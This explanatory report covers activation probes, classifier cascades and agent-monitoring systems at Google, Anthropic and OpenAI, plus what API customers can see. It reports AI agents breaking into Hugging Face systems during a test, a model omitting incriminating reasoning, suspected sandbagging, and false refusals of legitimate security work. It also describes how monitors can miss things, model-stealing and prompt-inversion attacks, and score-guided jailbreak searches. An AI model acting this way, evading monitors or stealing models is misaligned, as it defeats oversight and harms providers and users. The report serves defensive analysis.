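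None of the new designs reliably caught attacks that develop over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of them, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. One reason may be that the training data included only 41 such attacks. Another may be that the person's purpose becomes clear only from the whole conversation, not from any run of 10 tokens.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

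A cascade can use a language model's broader judgement without running the model on every request. Google's version applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

If the probe costs *c*ₚ per prompt, the language model costs *c*ₗ, and the system sends a fraction *d* of prompts to the language model, the average cost per prompt is *c*ₚ + *d* × *c*ₗ. Since *c*ₚ is close to zero, sending 8 per cent of prompts costs about 8 per cent as much as sending all of them. The saving is larger if the prompts the probe is uncertain about are shorter than average.

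To choose the thresholds, the team sorted the validation prompts by probe score and started from a policy of sending them all to the language model. It then reassigned prompts to the probe from both ends of the list, each time choosing the end that added the least error per language-model call avoided. Reassigning a prompt sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is right and the language model is wrong. For instance, the rolling-window probe flagged 6.71 per cent of short, legitimate security questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09 per cent.

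In the tests, a cascade of the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either had alone. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade could outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. They say in one place that the cascade with the lowest error passed 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, and in another that it passed about 3 per cent. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

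The cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Most of the cascades the team compared have overlapping confidence intervals, and the team appears to have chosen the lowest-error point using the test data, which would make it look slightly better than it is. The team argues that this does little harm because it varied only one quantity. Even if a cascade were no more accurate than Flash, the saving would be a strong reason to use it.

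A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, though. If an attack scores below the lower threshold, the language model never receives it. This would be a particular problem with the linear probe, which gives low scores to nearly all the long attacks. Even with a language model as backup, Google therefore needed a probe that could handle long prompts.

### Where the evidence stops

The study covers only prompts and doesn't test whether a probe can detect a harmful reply while the model is writing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked on that task with their own probes. A harmless request can still get a harmful answer, and in a bank's product the answer is often the bigger worry.

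The main results also concern cyber misuse alone. In a smaller set of experiments, the team trained the same designs on Gemma-2 9B, an open-weight Google model, for tasks such as judging whether statements are true or identifying a news story's subject. Each task used the same kind of data for training and testing. The attention probe did as well as the AlphaEvolve designs, with a median score of 0.975 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard logistic regression, a simple linear method, reached 0.944. An operator of an open model might therefore start with a simple probe and try the newer designs only if live traffic includes much longer prompts than the probe's training data.

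The attention probe also handled long prompts when the team included them in training, missing only 1.34 per cent of long attacks, but training then cost 22 times as much. Long prompts are difficult to train on because they produce so much data. If the activations were the size of the Qwen3-8B activations described earlier, a million-token prompt would fill about 8 gigabytes at a single layer, and a thousand such prompts would fill 8 terabytes. The team could load the short-prompt data all at once, but for long prompts it had to build a special system to move activations in and out of the processors' memory.

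Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

### What Google has disclosed about the deployment

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". Elsewhere they describe these as probes for cyberattack misuse and credit a Google group called Gemini Introspection with adding them.

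Google's paper discloses little about the probes in use. It does not identify the Gemini versions or products that have them, the deployed design or its thresholds. It reports no error rates from live traffic, so the evidence for how well the safeguard works comes from the test sets. It also omits what happens after a probe flags a request. Google might block the reply, send the case to a language model or record it for later review, and each would affect a customer differently.

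A bank that uses Gemini may care most about false alarms on legitimate security work. The rolling-window probe flagged 6.71 per cent of short security requests and 11.48 per cent of security conversations, although the second figure probably represents seven conversations out of 61. Google weights these mistakes one twenty-fifth as much as false alarms on ordinary traffic. That may be reasonable for a provider with many ordinary users, but a bank's security team would make these requests every day. If Gemini refused one, the team would need the probe's score or an explanation from Google to know whether the probe caused the refusal.

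Google's model documentation contains little information about probes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months before the probe research, describes safeguards that may include query filters, fine-tuning and input filtering. It does not mention activation probes, although "filtering" could include them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, from July 2026, states that the company had recently strengthened its safeguards against severe risks. That statement does not show whether probes were part of the change.

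## Probes on generated text in Claude and GPT models

Unlike the probes in Google's study, Anthropic's and OpenAI's probes also score the reply as the model writes it, so the companies can stop an answer partway through. This means scoring the unfinished text again at every token.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in the name is a written set of rules about what Claude may help with, and Anthropic uses it to generate training examples for its classifiers.

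### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic's previous system used two language models as classifiers. One read the prompt. The other read only the reply, so it could miss a dangerous answer whose wording looked innocent. For example, "Use twice as much of the second one" could be baking advice or a dangerous instruction, depending on the question.

An exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then reads new tokens of the reply in batches and judges them in the context of the whole conversation. Caching saves compute because the classifier doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. Anthropic's first exchange classifier still used about 50 per cent more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. It read replies with a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, whereas the earlier pair used a smaller model for this.

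Cunningham and colleagues reduced compute with a cascade, as Google did. In their first attempt, a language model about a third the size of the main classifier read every exchange and passed about 10 per cent on to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small model uses about 0.33 on every exchange and the main one adds 0.1 on average, for a total of 0.43. The small model then accounts for 77 per cent of the total, which is the share the paper reports, so it was the obvious place to save compute.

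### Replacing the first classifier with a probe

The final system screens every exchange with a linear probe on Sonnet 4.5's activations. Google's probes read a single layer halfway through the model. In Anthropic's experiments, a probe that read every layer did better than one that read only some, and it still took very little compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

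When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of production traffic. By the same rough accounting, average compute falls from 0.43 to 0.055, close to the eightfold reduction the paper reports relative to the earlier cascade. The reduction relative to the single exchange classifier is about fortyfold, but part of that comes from an updated main classifier, which had already cut compute by a factor of three.

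In Google's cascade, the language model decides the uncertain cases alone. Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the decision:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*ₚ + 0.45 × *z*ₗ

Here *z*ₚ is the probe's raw score and *z*ₗ is the language model's, and a higher score means the content is more likely to be harmful. If the probe gives 2 and the language model gives −1, the result is 0.65, which still leans towards harmful. If the language model gives −4 instead, the result falls to −0.7, which leans towards harmless.

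Anthropic combines the probe with a language-model classifier because the two tend to make different mistakes. Two language-model classifiers made more similar mistakes, so combining them helped less. One of the probe's weaknesses is a higher flag rate on harmless scientific requests, so a pharmaceutical company may have more of its traffic escalated than a bank.

### Smoothing scores as the reply grows

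Once the system flags a reply, it blocks everything that follows, so one stray high score could ruin a harmless answer. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

As with Google's rolling-window probe, a single odd token then has little effect.

On live traffic, the system uses an exponential moving average instead, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new score. If the fraction is a tenth, a single score of 10 among zeros raises the average to 1, and the average then shrinks by a tenth with each further token. Ten such scores in a row raise it to about 6.5. The server stores only one number per reply, whereas a window would need the last 16 scores.

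The training labels create another difficulty because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. Two examples might share an opening question about chemistry and differ only in the last paragraph, where one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

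Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's contribution to the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ). An opening that scores −5 then counts about 3,000 times less than a later passage that scores 3, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any passage that the probe confidently scores as harmful, which suits a system where a single flag ends the reply.

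### Refusals and attacks

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored requests without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the full system would have refused about 50, or 0.05 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those 50 came from people who wanted help with weapons. The 0.05 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of traffic that was harmless but would have been refused, not a false positive rate.

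The paper compares this with a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent for the original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. The improvement looks smaller in the paper's table of results. In that table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that worked on more than five of eight target questions about weapons.

| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | Production traffic refused (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
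|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The system with the probe refuses slightly more traffic than the two exchange-classifier systems that use more compute. For a provider, the large saving in compute outweighs the small increase in refusals.

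Red-teamers, whom Anthropic asked to break the safeguards, spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions). The lower rate in the last row is weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one vulnerabilities. Expert attackers outside the main programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models after the programme had found none. The result for the final system is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

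### Activation classifiers in GPT-5.6

OpenAI put activation classifiers on customer traffic with GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026 in three versions. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) documents the classifiers for Sol, the most capable version, and the cheaper Terra, but not for Luna, the fastest and least expensive. The classifiers cover cybersecurity as well as biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model.

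In higher-risk uses, the classifiers detect patterns that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content. The system then holds back the rest of the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The classifiers also help to sort conversations by topic, alongside an older type of topic classifier that OpenAI uses for Luna too. If any of these classifiers links a conversation to a sensitive area, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that applies OpenAI's list of threats and can block the reply.

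A bank's security team that asks Sol about flaws in the bank's own code should therefore expect the safety reasoner to read much of its traffic, while the bank's loan assistant should rarely trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first classifier in OpenAI's earlier systems looked for a topic. Anthropic's probe instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards as a whole block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but it gives no separate figure for the activation classifiers. It acknowledges that the safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the versions of Sol and Luna released that month have the same set of safeguards.

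Screening also depends on the customer. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue get Sol with its system-level cyber guardrails removed. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's July system card, which says that customers with trusted access are still monitored and still face some blocks. OpenAI may have loosened the rules later, or "removed" may be too strong. In either case, a bank's security team and its customer-service department could use the same model under different safeguards.

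### Monitoring OpenAI's own training and tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. No malicious customer was involved. OpenAI had been monitoring the internal work it considered riskiest, but it did not monitor every training run or other use where a model had tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider system in which activation classifiers run at every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These investigators become more sophisticated and use more compute as a case is escalated. They examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

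OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Even when everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep running for about an hour after the system first surfaces a concern. That delay may be acceptable in an isolated training run, but a bank whose agent can move money would need something faster, such as the GPT-5.6 classifiers, which can interrupt a reply as the model writes it.

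The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it covers. OpenAI doesn't break this figure down, but the investigators probably account for most of it, since linear probes use so little compute in Anthropic's system. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, so it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

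OpenAI's first account of the Astra monitoring, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was published on 7 August. It describes monitors that evaluate the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but does not mention activations. OpenAI either added the activation classifiers over the next 11 days or left them out of the first announcement.

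### Monitoring Astra's tool use for customers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with another monitoring system, this one for customers' sessions. It monitors all external use of Astra with tools for misaligned behaviour, meaning unauthorised actions by the model itself. If a bank gave Astra access to a database to reconcile accounts, the monitoring would apply even if nobody at the bank had done anything suspicious. OpenAI can pause or stop the task when the system detects a problem.

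According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fuller list of what the production monitor reads: inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and outputs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the system "parallels our internal setup". The production system may therefore also begin with activation classifiers, but a general resemblance does not establish that.

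| System | Activity covered | What it looks for | What the company describes it as reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe cascade | Customers' use of Sonnet 4.5 | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Activations, then the text of suspicious exchanges |
| GPT-5.6 safeguards | Customers' use of Sol and Terra | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Activations and text |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Its own training, tests and use of Astra | Unauthorised or destructive actions by the model | Activations, then reasoning and tool actions |
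| Astra misalignment monitoring | Customers' use of Astra with tools | Unauthorised actions by the model | Inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs |

Astra also has safeguards against misuse by customers, which build on those of GPT-5.6. *Path to Astra* mentions activation classifiers only for GPT-5.6. If Astra has them too, OpenAI would have had to train new ones.

### Why Astra's written reasoning raises interest in activations

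A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down the relevant reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, more often leave out incriminating information, and are sometimes empty. Astra is also much better at following user instructions about what its reasoning should look like. In chains of about 1,000 tokens, it followed them 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

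UK AISI also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve about half of competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra's figure could be inflated if similar problems had appeared in the training data. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries that UK AISI expected from OpenAI's API were missing, which is a further problem for businesses that depend on them.

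OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that needs a lot of written reasoning should still leave evidence. Highly destructive behaviour also tends to be obvious from the tool calls. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, is harder to detect because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it was deliberate. OpenAI concedes that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety-related tasks, but the system card does not report this as a finding.

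Activations are attractive here because any reasoning step the model takes passes through them, even if the model leaves it out of its written reasoning. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, for example, NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested that the model had not expressed in writing. A probe might similarly distinguish deliberate failure from honest failure. But developers would need examples of deliberate failure to train it, and a model that fails because researchers told it to may have different activations from one that fails for its own reasons.

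There is some disagreement about why Astra's reasoning became less informative. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that the loss is unrelated to OpenAI's use of "recurrent depth", which usually means running some layers several times before the model produces a token. More of the computation can then happen in activations and less in text, so if the post is right, later models with this design could be even harder to monitor through their writing.

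OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that it is investigating. Its internal system already begins with activation classifiers, but they only select cases for investigators, who then examine the model's reasoning and actions. If Astra had written nothing incriminating and its actions looked innocent, the investigators could dismiss a correct alarm. To replace chain-of-thought monitoring, a reading of activations would have to be reliable enough to act on without support from the text. In Anthropic's formula, the probe contributes to the final decision, but the problem is easier because dangerous instructions have to appear in the reply to be of use to anyone.

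### What customers can't find out

Anthropic has published the weights in its formula and the share of traffic its probe escalates. OpenAI has published its estimate of monitoring overhead and reports that GPT-5.6's combined safeguards detect 94.8 per cent of difficult test cases in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity. Neither company publishes the thresholds its live probes use, error rates by type of customer, or the scores that customers' requests receive.

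OpenAI says it withholds some details of its safeguards because they could help attackers. This is a good reason to keep thresholds secret, and probably scores too, since an attacker could keep rewording a request until its score fell. It is a weaker reason to withhold error rates by customer type, which would do little to help anyone get past a classifier.

Those rates could vary widely. If security and life-science customers made up 1 per cent of Anthropic's traffic and accounted for every refusal, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that the system refused 5 per cent of their requests. A bank can count the refusals it notices, but it can't tell how many of its requests the probe escalated or whether its refusal rate is normal for a bank.

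While preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations feedback that ordinary customers don't get. A custom API endpoint showed them the classifiers' labels in real time, along with the safety reasoner's chain of thought.

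## Token probabilities and the limits of commercial APIs

OpenAI's endpoint for its red-teamers returns a classifier's labels along with the text. Ordinary customers get much less, and they have lost some access since 2025 because the most capable recent models from OpenAI and Google no longer return token probabilities. Those were the closest thing to a reading of a model's internal state that customers could buy.

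### What the APIs return

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to a token, so −0.02 means about 98 per cent and −0.69 about 50 per cent. A bank that uses a model to sort messages into complaints and enquiries can use these figures to find doubtful cases and send them to a person. However, a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong token.

Google added log-probabilities to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, in July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". This was overstated, since log-probabilities show which words were close alternatives but not how the model arrived at them. A developer later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun rejecting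 his or her classifier's requests for five alternatives per token.

In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another forum user, J_Kvt, asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return them, with no reason given. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although someone in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. A third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer interface has no settings for requesting them.

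OpenAI's restriction depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra can return them, but only with reasoning turned off. Older models had fewer restrictions. For example, the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano.

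According to an error message that users quote in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The message doesn't include a reason, but one possibility is that the probabilities would be misleading. A model has usually settled on its answer after thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the answer's first word could have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different answer.

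Customers can't read the full reasoning either. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, they can request an encrypted copy of the reasoning tokens, store it and send it back with the next request. Anthropic offers summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, and that a field named "reasoning" in a data format may also trigger one. A bank that wants an audit trail could therefore cause a refusal by accident. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result instead.

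Some APIs also sell embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text and are mainly useful for search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the embeddings endpoint as unsupported for that model. A bank could get embeddings from another model, but they would contain no information about how Astra processed the text.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report some safeguard interventions. A blocked Claude request returns a refusal code and usually a category, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code for suspected cyber misuse.

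| Output | API or model | What the customer receives | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None (OpenAI) | 25 November 2026 |
| Log-probabilities | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only at reasoning effort "none" (OpenAI) | 25 November 2026 |
| Log-probabilities | Gemini 3.X | None, according to the reply to J_Kvt | 26 August 2026 |
| Log-probabilities | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Still working for J_Kvt | 26 August 2026 |
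| Log-probabilities | Claude | None in the example responses (Anthropic) | 24 November 2026 |
| Reasoning | OpenAI's Responses API | An encrypted copy (OpenAI) | 10 September 2026 |
| Reasoning | Claude | Summaries (Anthropic) | 24 November 2026 |
| Embeddings | GPT-6 Astra | None (OpenAI) | 24 October 2026 |
| Safety signals | Claude | Refusal code, category, short explanation (Anthropic) | 24 November 2026 |
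| Safety signals | OpenAI models rated High or Critical for cyber risk | Error code (OpenAI) | 25 November 2026 |
| Safety signals | GPT-6 Astra | Alerts about possible misalignment (OpenAI) | 25 November 2026 |
| Activations | OpenAI's Responses API | No such option among the optional outputs (OpenAI) | 10 September 2026 |
| Activations | Claude | None in the example responses (Anthropic) | 24 November 2026 |

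### What a customer learns when a safeguard fires

When a classifier blocks a Claude request, the customer receives a response marked as successful, with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that software that only checks for errors will miss these refusals. Refusals that Claude writes itself arrive as ordinary text, so the customer can at least tell whether the classifier or the model refused the request.

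The response normally includes one of five categories: cyber, biology, help with building competing AI models, extraction of Claude's reasoning, and general harms. The explanation adds little to the category name, as in Anthropic's cyber example, where the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". The documented fields don't include a score, the passage that caused the refusal, or the stage of the cascade that decided it. In an AWS example, Claude on Amazon Bedrock returns the same fields with slightly different wording.

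At the rates in Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a customer would learn of roughly one in 110 of a probe's alarms. If the customer were a bank, the rest might include a cluster of false alarms about one of its products, and the bank would have no way to notice.

A customer can also have another model answer a refused request. The customer can name up to three replacements or let Anthropic choose, and the response identifies the model that answered. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, requests that Claude Fable 5.1 refuses may go to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic may then send later turns of the conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour. A bank that has tested only one model on loan questions should therefore name its fallback and test that model too.

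OpenAI was slower to make such switches visible. When it began rerouting flagged requests away from its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, users saw a message about the switch only in an early test version of its command-line program, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI planned to add the message to its other programs within days.

Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of which classifiers are least likely to block harmless requests. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories: biology, competing models and reasoning extraction. It says these had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Cyber refusals before any output are free, so a bank's security team can infer that its requests fall in a category with a higher false positive rate, though Anthropic doesn't publish the rates.

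If suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer's entire organisation, unless the organisation sends a separate identifier for each end user. With identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. It acknowledges that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may flag legitimate defensive work. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block an individual identifier but currently cannot unblock it.

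Sometimes the only sign of a review is a delay, which can last several seconds with GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about such a check does not mean OpenAI has found a violation. Warnings can be harder to interpret. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes a warning that came about a day after a routine coding task. The response to his appeal didn't identify the prompt or the rule involved. This single account doesn't show how common the problem is.

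Customers who give Astra tools can subscribe to alerts from OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. Each alert identifies the request and gives its type, such as possible unintended data access or possible unintended destructive activity. It also includes a "customer-safe" reason, but OpenAI derives this from the type, and in its example the reason only restates the type. Customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI doesn't keep, get no reason. A bank that chose zero data retention to protect its customers would have to reconstruct the event from its own logs alone.

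OpenAI also warns that an agent may finish an action before the monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo what the agent has already done. There is no general way to resume the stopped conversation.

### How API outputs revealed the size of closed models

In 2024, two research teams showed that token probabilities reveal more about a closed model than providers had intended. Both used a property of how a model computes these probabilities. The model multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix with one row per token, which gives each token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

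Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the vocabulary has three tokens. If the tokens' rows in the matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their logits are *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. One prompt might give a hidden state of (2, 1) and logits of (2, 1, 3), and another a hidden state of (−1, 4) and logits of (−1, 4, 3). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so every output lies in one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who sees only the logits can collect a few outputs, notice that they lie in a plane, and conclude that the hidden state has two numbers.

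Real models work the same way on a larger scale. For a vocabulary of *v* tokens and a hidden state of *d* numbers, the logits from *n* prompts form a matrix

*Q* = *WH*

where *W* is the *v* × *d* output matrix and the columns of *H* are the hidden states. The rank of *Q*, the number of independent directions among its columns, can't exceed *d*. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while *d* is only a few thousand. As researchers add outputs, the number of independent directions stops growing at *d*. Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant within each output, which adds at most one direction.

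APIs returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but some also let customers add a bias to any token's logit. If a bias of 20 puts a rare token 12 points ahead of a common one, the rare token must be 8 points behind without it. By repeating this for other tokens, an attacker could recover the values the API left out.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used such queries to recover the entire output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, for under $20. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated that model's hidden size at about 4,096. They also pointed out that customers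 could use the same geometry to detect unannounced changes to a model.

These attacks recovered a small part of each model. They reached only the last layer, and only up to an unknown change of coordinates. In the toy case, an outsider can find the plane but not the two axes that the model uses within it. That wouldn't matter to a linear probe, though. If *G* is the unknown change of coordinates, the outsider recovers *G*⁻¹*h* instead of the hidden state *h*, and

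*w* · *h* = (*G*ᵀ*w*) · (*G*⁻¹*h*)

so a probe *w* on the original state has an exact equivalent on the recovered one. An API that returned probabilities for every token would in effect let customers run linear probes on the final layer. Twenty probabilities per token are far too few for this, and the final layer isn't where Google's misuse probes read.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them. OpenAI stopped customers from using biases to read the log-probabilities of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues had also described a slower attack that needs no log-probabilities, in which the attacker raises a token's bias until the model picks that token. The later removal of log-probabilities from newer models is a stricter limit, but neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum links it to these attacks.

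### Reasons for withholding activations

Returning activations would make a model easier to copy. With the inputs and outputs of a single layer for enough tokens, a competitor could train a replica of that layer separately, which is easier than training a whole network from text. Limiting customers to their own traffic would not prevent this, because every customer's text passes through the same weights. A conversation of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 examples for each layer. A probe score reveals far less, because it reduces a whole reply to one number.

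Competitors can also imitate a model without reconstructing its weights, by training their own model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it works better when the outputs contain more information. For example, a list of probabilities shows how likely the model was to give other answers, which the text alone doesn't show. Anthropic's API documentation lists reasoning extraction among the refusal categories that are billed, and its help page lists distillation in the same place, so Anthropic probably hides Claude's full reasoning at least partly to prevent imitation.

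Through an API alone, a provider can't easily tell a bank from a competitor posing as one. But providers already vet customers before granting other kinds of sensitive access. OpenAI approves particular organisations and projects for its cyber programmes, and customers must register their network addresses before they use GPT-6 Cyber. A provider could vet a bank in much the same way before giving it readings of a model's internal state. The risk of imitation is therefore a better argument against giving activations to everyone than against giving them to a few known customers under contract.

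Hidden states can also reveal the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state. The paper's algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the model reproduces the observed state. Because this requires running the model, a bank couldn't use the algorithm on a closed model, but someone with the weights could use it to recover prompts from activations the bank had stored.

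Log-probabilities can be enough for a less exact attack. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the probabilities at several successive tokens. On one test set, it recovered 60 per cent of prompts exactly, compared with 17 per cent for the earlier method. They compressed the probabilities to fit them into the model, using the same geometry that had revealed hidden sizes in 2024.

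The risk that activations reveal prompts is a weak reason to withhold them from a bank that reads only its own traffic, because the bank already has those prompts. The provider has more to lose, because activations could expose any hidden system message it may add, and activations at the reasoning tokens could expose the reasoning it encrypts or summarises. The bank would also need to protect the activations as carefully as the conversations themselves, since removing the text would not make them anonymous.

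Visible scores would weaken misuse detectors the most, because attackers could see whether each rewording of a refused request had helped, which a refusal alone doesn't show. OpenAI uses automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, and outsiders could automate their own search more easily if every attempt returned a score. Anthropic charges for some refusals, partly to disrupt large-scale efforts to get around its safeguards, which makes even attempts without scores more expensive.

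A thief with the bank's API key might run such a search, even though an honest bank wouldn't. The risk is much smaller if the provider shares a monthly count of escalated requests, or a score for something like misquoted loan terms. A provider with good reason to withhold raw activations could still share either of these, and there are ways to let outsiders compute on activations without handing them over.

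### Dependence on the provider's monitoring

A bank remains responsible for what its assistant tells customers and what its agents do with their money. It can log the text and tool calls and run its own classifiers on them. For anything that shows up only in activations, the bank depends on the provider to choose what to look for, set the thresholds and decide what to disclose. The provider can also change these choices. OpenAI notes that its enforcement criteria may change with real-world usage or new models, so a workflow that passed every check one month could fail the next.

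Providers can reply that they have far more data. A bank that sends 20,000 requests a month would expect about 10 refusals at the 0.05 per cent rate from Anthropic's trial. It would expect 6 at a rate of 0.03 per cent and 14 at 0.07 per cent, and chance alone could easily hide differences that small. A provider can measure the rate over millions of requests and notice when someone tries the same attack through several accounts. It can also train a detector on its examples of weapons requests, which a bank has no good reason to collect.

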